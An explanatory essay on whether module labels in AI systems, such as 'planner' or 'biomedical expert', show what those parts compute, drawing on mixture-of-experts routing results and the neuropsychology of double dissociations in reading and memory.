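# Does Modular Architecture in AI Systems Show What Each Part Computes?

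## What does it mean to say that a part of an AI system computes something?

Engineers often build an AI system out of named parts, so that one part may be called a planner and another an expert on medicine. In most current systems, the parts are neural networks or pieces of a single neural network. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. A part's name, or module label, usually describes what the designers hoped the part would do. Readers tend to assume that if a system has a separate part labeled a planner, that part plans.

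A module's label may not describe what the module computes, even when the module is a separate part of the code. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to solve hard Sudokus and find paths through mazes from about 1,000 training examples. It has two modules, and the paper describes the high-level one as "responsible for slow, abstract planning". This module is slow by design, since it updates once for every several updates of the low-level module and doesn't change in between. But the design doesn't guarantee that it plans, and training compares the network's answers with the correct answers without using any examples of plans.

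In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) turned two ordinary language models into mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of several parallel subnetworks, called experts. Each converted layer had a general, a legal and a biomedical expert, and the router picked two of the three. Under four existing training recipes, the router's picks included the designated expert for only 43 to 70 percent of legal and biomedical inputs. Random picks would include it 67 percent of the time, so in those models a reader could learn almost nothing from an expert's label about which inputs reached it. When they first trained the router to tell the domains apart, and then let each domain's examples change only the matching expert and the router, the figure rose to between 90 and 98 percent, although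 the labels were the same. Even these higher figures measure only how often the router picked the expert, not what the expert did with the input.

### Structure and function

The word "modular" covers two properties, and a system can have one without the other. Structural modularity means that a system is divided into parts with dense connections inside each part and few between parts. Anyone with the wiring diagram can check for it, and network scientists have a standard score for it, called Q. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part carries out one task and not others, which cannot be determined from the wiring diagram alone. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* describes architectural modularity as a property of the explicit connections between neurons, and functional modularity as one that appears only in how the neurons behave.

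In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) take four features of a functional module from the philosophy of mind. Such a module performs only a sub-function of a larger task, operates only on specific kinds of input, can be damaged without stopping other modules from working, and has restricted access to information held elsewhere. Only restricted access is close to a fact about wiring, since a part with few incoming connections cannot receive much information.

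People still infer function from structure. According to *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), work on biological networks implicitly assumes that structural modularity is sufficient for functional modularity, an assumption that has recently been challenged. In engineering, separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee that they will have meaningful roles (*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, 2026). The converse inference also fails, because specialised functions can emerge in networks that nobody divided into modules (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026).

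It can also be unclear what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that two computations can be separate even when every neuron takes part in both. Each computation then occupies its own subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity that may be spread over many neurons. If they are right, the part that performs a computation may not match any component in the designers' diagram.

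### Senses of "module"

Before the word "modular" was applied to AI, Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used it for mental systems that are, roughly, "domain specific, innately specified, hardwired, autonomous, and not assembled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) counts nine features on Fodor's full list, including speed and automatic operation. The most important is encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The classic example is a visual illusion in which two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing in and one with arrowheads pointing out, still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. Fodor treated modularity as a matter of degree and declined to define it strictly.

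A planning module is close to a contradiction by this standard. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning and forming beliefs were not. His reason was that anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe, and an encapsulated system cannot access most of that knowledge.

Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, proposed a much weaker definition: a cognitive system is modular when and only when it is domain-specific, meaning it deals with one restricted kind of subject matter. Whether a proposed module has the other properties on Fodor's list, including innateness, is then an empirical question. Not everyone accepted this definition. Butterfill (2007), in *What are modules and what is their role in development*, describes some theorists who treat encapsulation as the essence of modularity and others who deny that modules have it at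 all.

*Modularity and community structure in networks* uses the network scientist's sense of a module, which is a group of points with many links inside it and few to other groups. The group might be a set of web pages on one topic or a circle of friends, but the links alone define it, without reference to minds or tasks.

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a separate block in the architecture, so it has some kind of structural boundary. It is not a module in Fodor's sense, because its weights come from training and its input has usually passed through earlier layers that mix information from across the text. Calling it a "biomedical expert" implies that it is domain-specific, which is Coltheart's sense of modularity, and that claim needs testing.

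For centuries, psychologists divided the mind into faculties, such as judgment and memory. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) describes an ambiguity in that tradition which the word "module" has inherited. A faculty of judgment could be the ability to judge or the structure that makes judging possible. Similarly, "the system has a planner" could mean that the system can plan or that it contains a part that does the planning, and a system could plan without containing such a part. Samuels also reports the old complaint that faculties explain nothing, because saying that people reason because they have a faculty of reason only restates that they reason. A module label is open to the same complaint until someone says what function the part computes and checks that the part computes it.

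He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to explain three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might work in decimal digits, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or in binary. At the implementation level, it might be made of gears or silicon. A module label is nearly always a claim at the computational level, about which outputs go with which inputs. Two modules could both be correctly labelled planners and use quite different methods, and a list of the neurons active during planning would not by itself show that either module plans.

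### What code fixes and what training fixes

Suppose a programmer writes a function called "to Celsius" that subtracts 32 from a number and multiplies the result by 5/9. The name might be wrong, as function names often are, but the code determines what the function does with any number, and anyone who knows the programming language can read the code to find out.

A learned module has no such text. Its designers fix its size, what it receives and where its output goes. Training then sets its weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the system's final outputs are from the desired ones.

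An invented example shows how little this need say about any one part. A system turns English into French with two learned modules, a translator and a checker. The translator takes an English sentence x and produces a draft d = f(x). The checker takes both the sentence and the draft and produces the final text y = g(x, d). The draft travels as numbers, so that training can adjust both modules together, and the loss L compares y with a human translation. For a weight θ inside the translator, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change on the loss:

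∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂d · ∂d/∂θ

This product includes no comparison of the draft with French, and the modules' names don't affect it. If the translator scrambled its draft in some reversible way and the checker unscrambled it, y and the loss would stay the same. If the checker came to translate directly from the English without using the draft, ∂y/∂d would be zero and the translator would stop receiving any training signal. The intended division of labour is one of many that reach the same loss. Training may well produce it, and designers can encourage it by adding a term to the loss that compares the draft with a reference translation.

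Fodor made a related point about minds. Nobody can tell from a cognitive system's inputs and outputs alone whether it is one basic mechanism or an assembly of smaller ones; one has to look inside. Researchers can at least look inside artificial networks, since they can record and change every number in the system.

### Four claims in one label

To say of the system above that "the translator translates" is to make up to four claims, and they need different evidence.

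1. Performance: the part carries out the named task.
2. Necessity: the system needs the part for that task.
3. Exclusivity: the part does nothing else of importance.
4. Generality: all this holds on new inputs, including kinds that nobody tested.

A part can perform a task even when the system doesn't need it to. Suppose the translator writes excellent French drafts, but the checker, which also receives the English, has learned to translate by itself and makes almost no use of them. An engineer could delete the translator and the final text would be as good as before. Anyone who monitored this system through the drafts would see real translations that have almost no influence on the output.

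A system can need a module for one function even if the module also performs another. In another version of the example, the checker cannot translate, so the output collapses without the translator module. But the human translators who supplied the training examples left out insults, and the module learned to do the same, so it censors text as well as translating it.

Exclusivity can hold without generality. Imagine a third version in which, on every news report the designers try, the translator translates, the system depends on it, and it does nothing else. But when the input is a recipe, the translator passes the English through unchanged and the checker produces the French.

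### Ablation, probes and activation patching

Researchers have three basic tools for testing such claims on a trained network.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a part to see which abilities suffer; neuroscientists would call it a lesion. Researchers often set the part's activity to zero or replace it with an average. Ablation bears most directly on necessity, but it also bears on exclusivity if researchers measure other abilities too. Two ablations that each impair the task the other spares form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists prize. Ablation can mislead about performance. In Wang and colleagues' network, the final answer comes from the high-level module's state, so deleting that module would leave no answer, whether or not the module plans.

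Building a new system without the part is a different experiment. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a later examination of the same design, reports that a version with only a low-level module, enlarged to eight layers, performed about as well as the original. So a network can reach similar scores without a separate planner. It is still an open question what the high-level module does in the original trained network.

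A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a part's activity. Béna and Goodman use probes on networks whose two modules together process a pair of handwritten digits. They freeze the trained network, then train a separate classifier to name a digit from one module's activity alone. A module counts as specialised if the classifier can name one digit from it much better than the other. This tests both performance and exclusivity, but it provides only weak evidence of either. A part can contain information that it merely passes along or that nothing later in the network uses, so a probe provides no evidence about necessity. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson. An observer can read a car's speed from a picture of its speedometer but learns very little about what moves the car.

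Activation patching replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another, to test what the activity causes. For example, a researcher can save the translator's activity on "The dog is asleep" and paste it in while the translation system runs on "The cat is asleep". If the final French is about a dog, the translator's activity determined the noun. If it is still about a cat, the checker took the noun from the English. Patching gives better evidence of performance than a probe does, because it tests whether the activity has the effect that the label implies. It can also test exclusivity. "He began to eat" and "He started to eat" have the same natural French translation, so swapping the translator's activity between them should not change the output. If it does, the draft carries something besides the translation.

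A single run of these tests cannot show that a result holds in general, because it covers only the inputs that someone chose. The translator that fails on recipes would pass every test run on news reports. Repeating the tests on other kinds of text would reveal the failure only if someone thought to include recipes.

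## What do selective losses after brain damage show about the parts of a mind?

People were drawing conclusions about the mind from brain damage long before there were artificial networks to ablate. In the second half of the nineteenth century, neurologists such as Lichtheim and Wernicke studied how speech and reading broke down after brain injuries, and drew box-and-arrow diagrams of the undamaged language system. Caramazza and Coltheart, in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), trace cognitive neuropsychology back to these "diagram-makers". The field took its modern form in the 1960s. Its researchers cannot choose where a stroke does its damage or check a diagram by observing the mind directly, so they have argued for decades about what a pattern of losses can show.

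### Two readers and two routes

English has regular words, such as MINT, which sound the way their spelling suggests, and irregular words, such as PINT, which don't. A fluent reader can also pronounce a non-word they have never seen, such as SLINT.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes two patients whose reading failed in opposite ways. KT, who had surface dyslexia, read every regular word and every non-word but only 47 percent of irregular words (McCarthy and Warrington, 1986). WB, who had phonological dyslexia, read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words (Funnell, 1983).

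KT's scores are a single dissociation, meaning that damage impaired one task much more than another. They don't show that the two tasks use different machinery, because irregular words may be harder, in which case a single, partly damaged reading mechanism would fail on them first. WB's scores alone would allow a similar explanation, with non-words as the harder task. But the two explanations conflict, because if irregular words demand more of the mechanism than non-words do, WB should have lost irregular words first.

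The two patients form a double dissociation, since each did well on the task that the other failed. A natural explanation is that each task needs something the other doesn't, and that each patient lost what was needed only for the task they failed.

The two-route model of reading is a proposal about what those things are. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) sets out a version in which a lexical route looks up a whole word in the reader's stored vocabulary and retrieves its pronunciation, while a non-lexical route converts letters and letter groups into sounds by rule. Either route can handle MINT, but only the lexical route gets PINT right. Only the non-lexical route can pronounce SLINT, a made-up word that isn't in the stored vocabulary.

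Damage to the lexical route should therefore impair the reading of irregular words but spare regular words and non-words. It should also lead readers to pronounce PINT to rhyme with MINT, and people with surface dyslexia do make mistakes of this kind. Damage to the non-lexical route should impair the reading of non-words but spare familiar words, whether regular or irregular. KT fits the first pattern and WB the second. KT still read nearly half of the irregular words, however, so under this model the damage to KT's lexical route must have been partial.

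Another famous pair of cases involves memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. In the leading theory of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. That theory could explain HM, because the later stage could fail alone, but not KF, because damage to the earlier stage should have impaired both. Tim Shallice told the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington that such a case was "theoretically impossible" when she first described KF to him, but they later published it together.

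### What the inference assumes

Using patients KT and WB to draw conclusions about a healthy person's reading system requires several assumptions. Fischer-Baum and Campana list four in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017): the mind consists of somewhat separate functional modules, local brain damage can impair one module and leave others intact, all healthy people have roughly the same modules, and damage does not create new ones.

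Coltheart pointed out that a mind might contain separate modules whose machinery is spread through the same brain tissue. Almost any injury would then harm nearly all of them, and no double dissociation would appear. So failing to find a double dissociation is poor evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

The third assumption, universality, matters because KT and WB are different people. If their reading systems already differed before their injuries, their opposite losses might reflect that difference, and there would be no single normal system to infer from the two cases. Shallice later objected that the assumption ignores real differences between healthy people.

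Only the assumption that damage creates nothing new is specific to research on patients. In *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, Caramazza (1986) called it transparency, meaning that the damaged system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" apart from a local change. Coltheart called it subtractivity, meaning that damage can delete or impair boxes and arrows but cannot add any. Caramazza also argued that researchers should study patients one at a time, because no two injuries are alike and averaging the scores of patients with the same diagnosis mixes different kinds of damage.

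Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that the brain can reorganise after injury without violating subtractivity, because reorganisation need not involve any new mental function. When a stroke damages the area on the left side of the brain that responds most to written words, scans often show extra activity in the matching area on the right. The same function may have moved, or the patient may now depend on a weaker pathway that was always there. In either case, the mental functions and the connections between them are unchanged. This argument defends conclusions about which modules exist but not about where they are, since a patient who has lost the usual area may still perform the task with another.

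In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), Farah argued against a closely related assumption, that undamaged parts go on working as before. In a system whose parts constantly influence one another, a healthy part may behave differently when it loses its usual input from a damaged one. A patient's errors would then reflect these changes in healthy parts as well as the loss of what the damaged part contributed.

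Researchers in the field mostly defend these assumptions by pointing out that conclusions drawn from patients have often agreed with evidence from other methods. This is a reasonable defence of the programme as a whole, but the assumptions may still fail for a particular patient.

### Opposite patterns from one mechanism

Even if all four assumptions hold, a pattern of losses can mislead. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run. Running uses the same lungs and muscles as walking but demands more of them, so this difference doesn't show that the two abilities depend on separate parts. Shallice called this kind of dissociation a resource artefact.

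It might seem that a double dissociation would be immune, since nobody can run but not walk. Shallice showed that it isn't. Suppose that one mechanism carries out two tasks, and give its remaining capacity a number from 100 (undamaged) down to 0. Task I has plenty of slack, so performance holds up under mild damage and then collapses. Task II loses a point for every point of capacity. These invented scores follow from that:

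| Capacity left | Score on task I | Score on task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no damage) | 100 | 100 |
| 70 (mild damage) | 95 | 70 |
| 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 40 (severe damage) | 10 | 40 |

The patient with mild damage does 25 points better on task I than on task II, while the patient with severe damage does 30 points better on task II. These large dissociations run in opposite directions even though there is only one mechanism, because the curves cross and the patients happen to fall on either side of the crossing.

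We can catch this by comparing the patients with each other on each task. Here the mildly damaged patient scores higher on both, 95 to 10 and 70 to 40. If there is only one capacity, and more of it never makes performance worse, then whoever has more of it will do at least as well on every task. So when patient A clearly beats patient B on task I, and B clearly beats A on task II, different amounts of damage to a single capacity cannot explain the results.

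Researchers have often required instead that each patient score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. An artefact can meet this standard, even though it sounds stricter. Say the normal range starts at 90. One patient scores 100 on task I and 89 on task II, and another scores 20 and 91. Both meet the standard, but the difference between 89 and 91 could easily be chance. Without that difference, the second patient may just have more damage to the same mechanism.

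KT read non-words far better than WB did. WB read 90 percent of real words overall, and if WB's score for irregular words was close to that, WB read those far better than KT, who read 47 percent of them. Damage to a single reading capacity, more severe in one patient than in the other, would not produce these differences between them.

### Double dissociations without separate systems

Shallice described several possibilities, besides a separate system for each task, that remain after a single capacity has been ruled out. For example, two modules might both contribute to both tasks, with task I depending more on the first and task II more on the second. Partial damage to either module would then mainly impair the task that depends on it more. Naming either module after a task would be wrong, even though both modules are real.

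A double dissociation may also appear in a system that has no modules. In one of Shallice's examples, two people have blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse problem. By the usual standard, seeing at 9 degrees and seeing at 15 degrees are doubly dissociated, yet the cells responsible belong to one continuous processing space, which is damaged at different points in the two people. Bullinaria notes that Shallice also lists overlapping processing regions and coupled systems as non-modular arrangements that can produce dissociations.

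Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), considers two tasks that share almost all their machinery but each need one tiny component of their own. Damage to one of those components could abolish one task completely and leave the other untouched, so even an extreme dissociation can occur between nearly identical systems. Chater compares this to food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, but this doesn't mean that people have a separate digestive system for each food.

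In Chater's next example, two tasks dissociate because an injury leaves a back-up for one and not the other, with no special component involved. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures a leg can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. This is a double dissociation, even though a healthy person does both tasks with the same limbs.

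These cases differ in how much they weaken the evidence from a double dissociation. In the prawns and peanuts case, the two tasks do differ in at least one component, and the double dissociation detects that, but it doesn't show how large the component is. The blackboard case weakens the evidence more, because the difference between the tasks lies in what people do after an injury.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) showed in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, so neither pattern proves that there are two processes. The argument above against a single capacity assumed that having more of it never worsens performance, which can be false. In a memory test where people say whether they have seen each word before, someone who says "yes" readily will recognise more of the old words but wrongly accept more of the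 new ones. If one injury makes a patient say "yes" too readily and another makes a patient too cautious, the first patient will do better on old words and the second on new ones, even though both injuries affected the same tendency to say "yes".

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. For the same pair of tasks, one change in conditions must move both scores in the same direction, and another must move them in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij explain the reasoning in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose that a single process p determines both scores, so that t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p), and that each function either always rises or always falls as p increases. The scores then always move in the same direction if both functions rise or both fall, and always in opposite directions if one rises and the other falls. Neither arrangement can produce both findings,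 so a reversed association rules out a single process.

Contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner held, this stricter pattern does not require the two processes to be independent of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counter-example in which the first process completely determines the second. Let the score on one task be t₁ = p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ represent the two processes, and let p₂ = −p₁². Then t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other task keeps rising with p₁, the two scores move together at first and then in opposite directions. So the pattern shows only that more than one process is at work, and only if each process affects each task in a consistent direction.

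Researchers have since added more counter-examples by deliberately damaging artificial networks and a small electronic circuit.

A different complaint concerns how researchers choose their patients. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argued in 2001 that the search for dissociations assumes the modularity it is supposed to reveal. Real injuries are messy, so researchers look for "pure" cases, in which only one module is damaged. But deciding which cases are pure requires a theory of what the modules are. Using a standard double dissociation in reading as their example, Van Orden and colleagues argued that modular theorists never settle on fixed criteria for purity. On their account, researchers with competing theories require ever purer cases, exclude patients for more and more reasons, and divide the mind into more and more modules. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, compared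 positing a new module for each observation to "inventing a separate deity for every thing".

This is a serious objection to excluding patients whose results don't fit a theory, but it doesn't apply to every case. Shallice expected the opposite of KF's test results and changed theories because of them.

### Evidence for the best explanation

Davies accepts that no double dissociation proves that there are separate modules, but doesn't think this matters much, because no observation in any science logically entails the theory that explains it. Psychologists infer a great deal from reaction times, and nobody objects that reaction times prove nothing. Davies and Coltheart both hold that researchers argue from a double dissociation to the best available explanation. On their view, the evidence supports separate modules if they explain it better than the alternatives do, and the conclusion can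 change when someone thinks of a better alternative.

Some of the field's own language encouraged the stronger reading. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, described it as what was needed for "conclusive proof". But by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was writing of its "logical insufficiency", and in 1988 Shallice complained that people had begun to treat explanations based on separate subsystems almost as logical inferences.

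Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation can be good evidence without being proof. Call the theory of a single system T₁, the theory of two systems T₂, and the double dissociation D. Then:

Pr(T₂|D) / Pr(T₁|D) = [Pr(D|T₂) / Pr(D|T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The last ratio is how probable the two theories were relative to each other before anyone saw the patients. The ratio before it is how many times more probable the double dissociation is if there are two systems than if there is one.

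Davies imagines a brain with just two locations, left and right. If a single system spreads over the whole brain, two injured patients have a small chance, say 0.001, of showing a double dissociation anyway. If there are two systems, Davies treats it as equally likely that both spread over the whole brain or that each has its own location. If both are spread out, the chance is again 0.001. If they have separate locations, the chance is 0.1 when the two patients have injuries in different places and zero when the injuries are in the same place. These two injury patterns are also equally likely, so the average is 0.05. The overall chance given two systems is therefore the average of 0.001 and 0.05, or 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the chance given one system.

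If brain scans then show that the two patients' injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. But this assumes that the systems are in the same places in both patients. If the two systems were as likely to be swapped as not, the ratio would stay at 25.5.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the evidence can greatly weaken a view without overturning it. Someone who began by thinking that a single system was 100 times as probable as two systems should now think it only about four times as probable.

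We can add a third theory to the example, in which the two tasks share everything except one small component each. If these components are as likely to have separate locations as the two full systems were, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.0255 under both this theory and the theory of two separate systems. The patients' results are then evidence for each of these theories over a single undivided system, but they give no reason to prefer one to the other. Davies can answer Dunn and Kirsner by pointing out that evidence need not be proof, but answering Chater's example requires some other kind of evidence.

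So the defence works, but calling an explanation the best means nothing until someone says what the alternatives are. When theories were drawn as box-and-arrow diagrams, there was often only one candidate, because a diagram with a box for each task obviously allowed for a double dissociation, while a diagram with shared boxes gave no indication of how one could arise. Davies thinks the main contribution of artificial neural networks to this field was to supply worked-out rival explanations and so, in Davies's phrase, "longer shortlists".

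KF's case was powerful because the scores were hard to reconcile with a specific rival theory. The same was true of GR, a patient with a head wound who read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". According to the leading theory of the time, readers had to turn print into sound before they could reach its meaning, but GR was getting some of the meaning without the sound. Each case was evidence against a theory even without a second patient who had the opposite loss. Chater, though sceptical about double dissociation, agrees that a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories when whole classes of them cannot reproduce it.

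Reading is a good test of how far the method can go when both sides have a serious theory. The main rival to the model with a vocabulary route and a rule route also has two pathways. One goes directly from print to sound and helps with all words, including irregular ones. The other goes through meaning, and many readers depend on it for irregular words. On this theory, damage to the pathway through meaning can cause surface dyslexia. Its supporters argue that it also explains why people who are losing their knowledge of word meanings often misread irregular words, which the older model has to explain by the two abilities being near each other in the brain.

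Coltheart and colleagues replied that some patients with damaged knowledge of meaning still read rare irregular words normally. The other side answered that people differ, and that these patients had relied less on meaning before they fell ill. Coltheart called this answer circular and unfalsifiable. It is hard to check, because there may be no independent evidence of how a patient's reading system worked beforehand.

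After decades of work on patients like KT and WB, both sides accept that there are two pathways but disagree about what each one computes. This is discouraging for anyone interested in module labels, because the double dissociation was much better at showing that there was more than one part than at showing how to label each part.

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, was more pessimistic still, and argued that data from patients may not be enough to identify the correct architecture of the mind. Jeffrey Bub disputed this, and *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, which analyzes their exchange, concludes that Glymour's argument needs modification. Davies responds that the data don't have to provide a procedure for discovering the right theory, as long as they can shift the balance between theories that people have already proposed. That seems right,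 though it means accepting that the correct theory may not be among them.

### From deficits to parts, and from parts to functions

Neuropsychologists use deficits to infer parts they can't see. In an AI system, the parts are visible and the question is what they do. The direction of an inference can change the value of a piece of evidence. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson comments on work that derived patterns of data from assumptions about modules. Henson points out that experimenters usually want to infer modules from data, and that this reverses the relative value of the patterns.

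Teuber's original problem was closer to the AI case than most of what followed. He started with a known place, the temporal lobes, and a known effect of damage there, an impaired ability to tell things apart by sight. A single lesion can't show whether other areas also contribute to this ability, or whether the temporal lobes contribute to anything else. Karl Lashley had found that rats lost the ability to discriminate brightness only when damage hit one particular area of the cortex. Damage to that area also made them lose the habit of running a maze, but damage of the same size anywhere else in the cortex did so equally. An experimenter who lesioned only that area might have wrongly concluded that it was a module for running mazes.

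Engineers have advantages that Teuber and Lashley lacked. They can choose exactly what to remove and how much. They can test the same system before and after the damage, which would have settled the argument about how patients read before they fell ill. They can damage one copy of a network in one place and an identical copy in another, so they don't have to assume that two individuals started out alike. Unless someone trains the network further, its weights don't change after the damage, although its remaining parts may behave differently without their usual input.

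Unequal demands, shared machinery and back-ups remain problems. Suppose an engineer deletes a model's legal expert and only its legal answers get worse. The engineer then restores it and deletes the biomedical expert, and only the medical answers get worse. This double dissociation, with known lesions in a known system, is good evidence that the two experts contribute different things. But the losses would be the same whether the legal expert supplies legal reasoning, as its label suggests, or supplies a few hundred technical terms to reasoning that happens elsewhere.

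## Can damage produce a double dissociation in a network without modules?

Someone who builds an artificial network knows how it is divided up, so they can damage one without modules and see whether a double dissociation appears. Wood did this in 1978 in *Variations on a Theme of Lashley*, and Sartori did it again in 1988. Both used very small networks that associated one pattern with another, and both found what looked like double dissociations.

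*Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) describes two objections from Shallice. First, the damage had separated only associations, whereas neuropsychologists want to separate tasks. Second, the network had so few units that each one had a large effect on the whole, which is unlikely in a network of realistic size. Shallice concluded in 1988 that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation from two lesions in a "properly distributed network", in which many units contribute to every response.

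### Networks that read by way of meaning

In 1991 Hinton and Shallice published a larger model, which simulated a reading disorder called deep dyslexia. People with this disorder can't sound out non-words. When they read real words aloud, they sometimes say a word with a related meaning, such as "tree" for FOREST. They also make visual errors, such as "white" for WHILE. Box-and-arrow theories didn't explain why patients who make errors of meaning nearly always make visual errors too.

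Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe the model in *Deep Dyslexia*. Activity passed from 28 letter units through 40 hidden units to 68 units that each stood for a feature of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of wood". The meaning units also exchanged activity with 60 "clean-up" units, which let the network correct a rough first output over several steps. Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 short words until it produced the right features for each.

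The meaning of each word became an attractor, a pattern of activity that nearby patterns move towards. CAT and COT share letters, so they produce similar initial patterns, but each falls within the region that leads to the right meaning. Damage shifts the boundaries of these regions, so CAT can then lead to the meaning of "cot".

Nearly every kind of lesion caused errors of meaning, visual errors and errors of both kinds at once ("rat" for CAT), all at rates above chance. Damage near the letters caused more visual errors and damage near the meanings caused more errors of meaning, but even damage confined to the clean-up system caused some visual errors. A single lesion could therefore produce a set of symptoms that seemed to require several lesions.

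When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still got 75 percent of food words right but no more than 34 percent in any other category. A psychologist who saw a patient with these scores might well propose a separate store for knowledge of food. But no other lesion had this effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second copy of the network trained from different random weights.

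### Concrete and abstract words

Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones. The patient PW read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract words. The one known exception, CAV, read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones. CAV failed on words like MILK and TREE but could read APPLAUSE, EVIDENCE and INFERIOR. As with KT and WB, each patient clearly outperformed the other on one kind of word, so if their word lists were of similar difficulty, different amounts of damage to a single capacity can't explain the results.

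*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes a new version of the model that reproduced both patterns. The network had 231 units. It received a word's spelling through 32 units, which connected through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. Those connected through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The network also had 10 clean-up units for meanings and 10 for sounds.

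The 40 training words formed 20 pairs, each a concrete word and an abstract word one letter apart, such as TART and TACT. Concrete words had an average of 18.2 features of meaning, and abstract words had 4.7. Plaut and Shallice chose this difference because people find it easier to think of statements about things they can picture. The undamaged network pronounced all 40 words correctly, so any difference in accuracy between concrete and abstract words had to come from the damage.

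They then removed random connections from one place at a time, with 50 different lesions for each place and level of severity. Cutting connections from the letter units to the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, as in PW. Cutting connections to the semantic clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words, as in CAV, but only when half or more of those connections were gone. Milder damage there affected both kinds of word about equally.

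Plaut and Shallice attribute this to the clean-up units, which help concrete words much more than abstract ones. A concrete word switches on many features, and these drive the clean-up units strongly. If damage along the path from the letters makes the first guess slightly wrong, the clean-up units can often repair it. Because abstract words get less of this help, they depend more on the first guess being right, and a failure of the clean-up system affects them less.

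The undamaged network's behavior partly supported this explanation. When it processed concrete words, most clean-up units settled near 0 or 1, their minimum and maximum activity. For abstract words they tended to stay near 0.5, where they have little effect on the outcome. But Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to start clean-up closer to their final meanings than concrete words did, and they found the opposite.

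The clean-up units complete patterns of features, and they help process both concrete and abstract words. An abstract word with 18 features would presumably depend on them as much as a concrete word does. Anyone who saw only the lesion results might label these units "the concrete-word module", but that would be a mistake.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the result in more detail and argued that the network had no separable components. Some of its connections mattered more for one kind of word, but this specialisation had no clear relation to the network's structure.

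### The size of the network

Bullinaria and Chater suspected that many double dissociations in networks came from the networks being small. Their 1993 experiments show how this can happen. They trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to handle all 256 possible strings of eight ones and zeros. For 224 of these strings the rule was to copy the input. The other 32 began with 1111 or 0000, and for these the network had to copy the first five digits and flip the last three. These were the strongest dissociations in a typical network:

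| Damage | Errors on the 224 regular strings | Errors on the 32 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all weights by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Two lesions, each cutting a single connection, were enough to produce a double dissociation. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few of them still had a large effect on the output. Bullinaria and Chater say that these crucial units performed no identifiable function on their own. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them the rule unit and another the exception unit, even though the lesions seem to support those labels.

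Statistical tests did not reliably predict how often dissociations would arise by chance. In 10,000 trials on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, 293 showed a difference between regular strings and exceptions that the test predicted in only about 10. The test assumed that errors were independent, but a single weight in a network affects the output for many strings. On a different task, dissociations were rarer than the test predicted.

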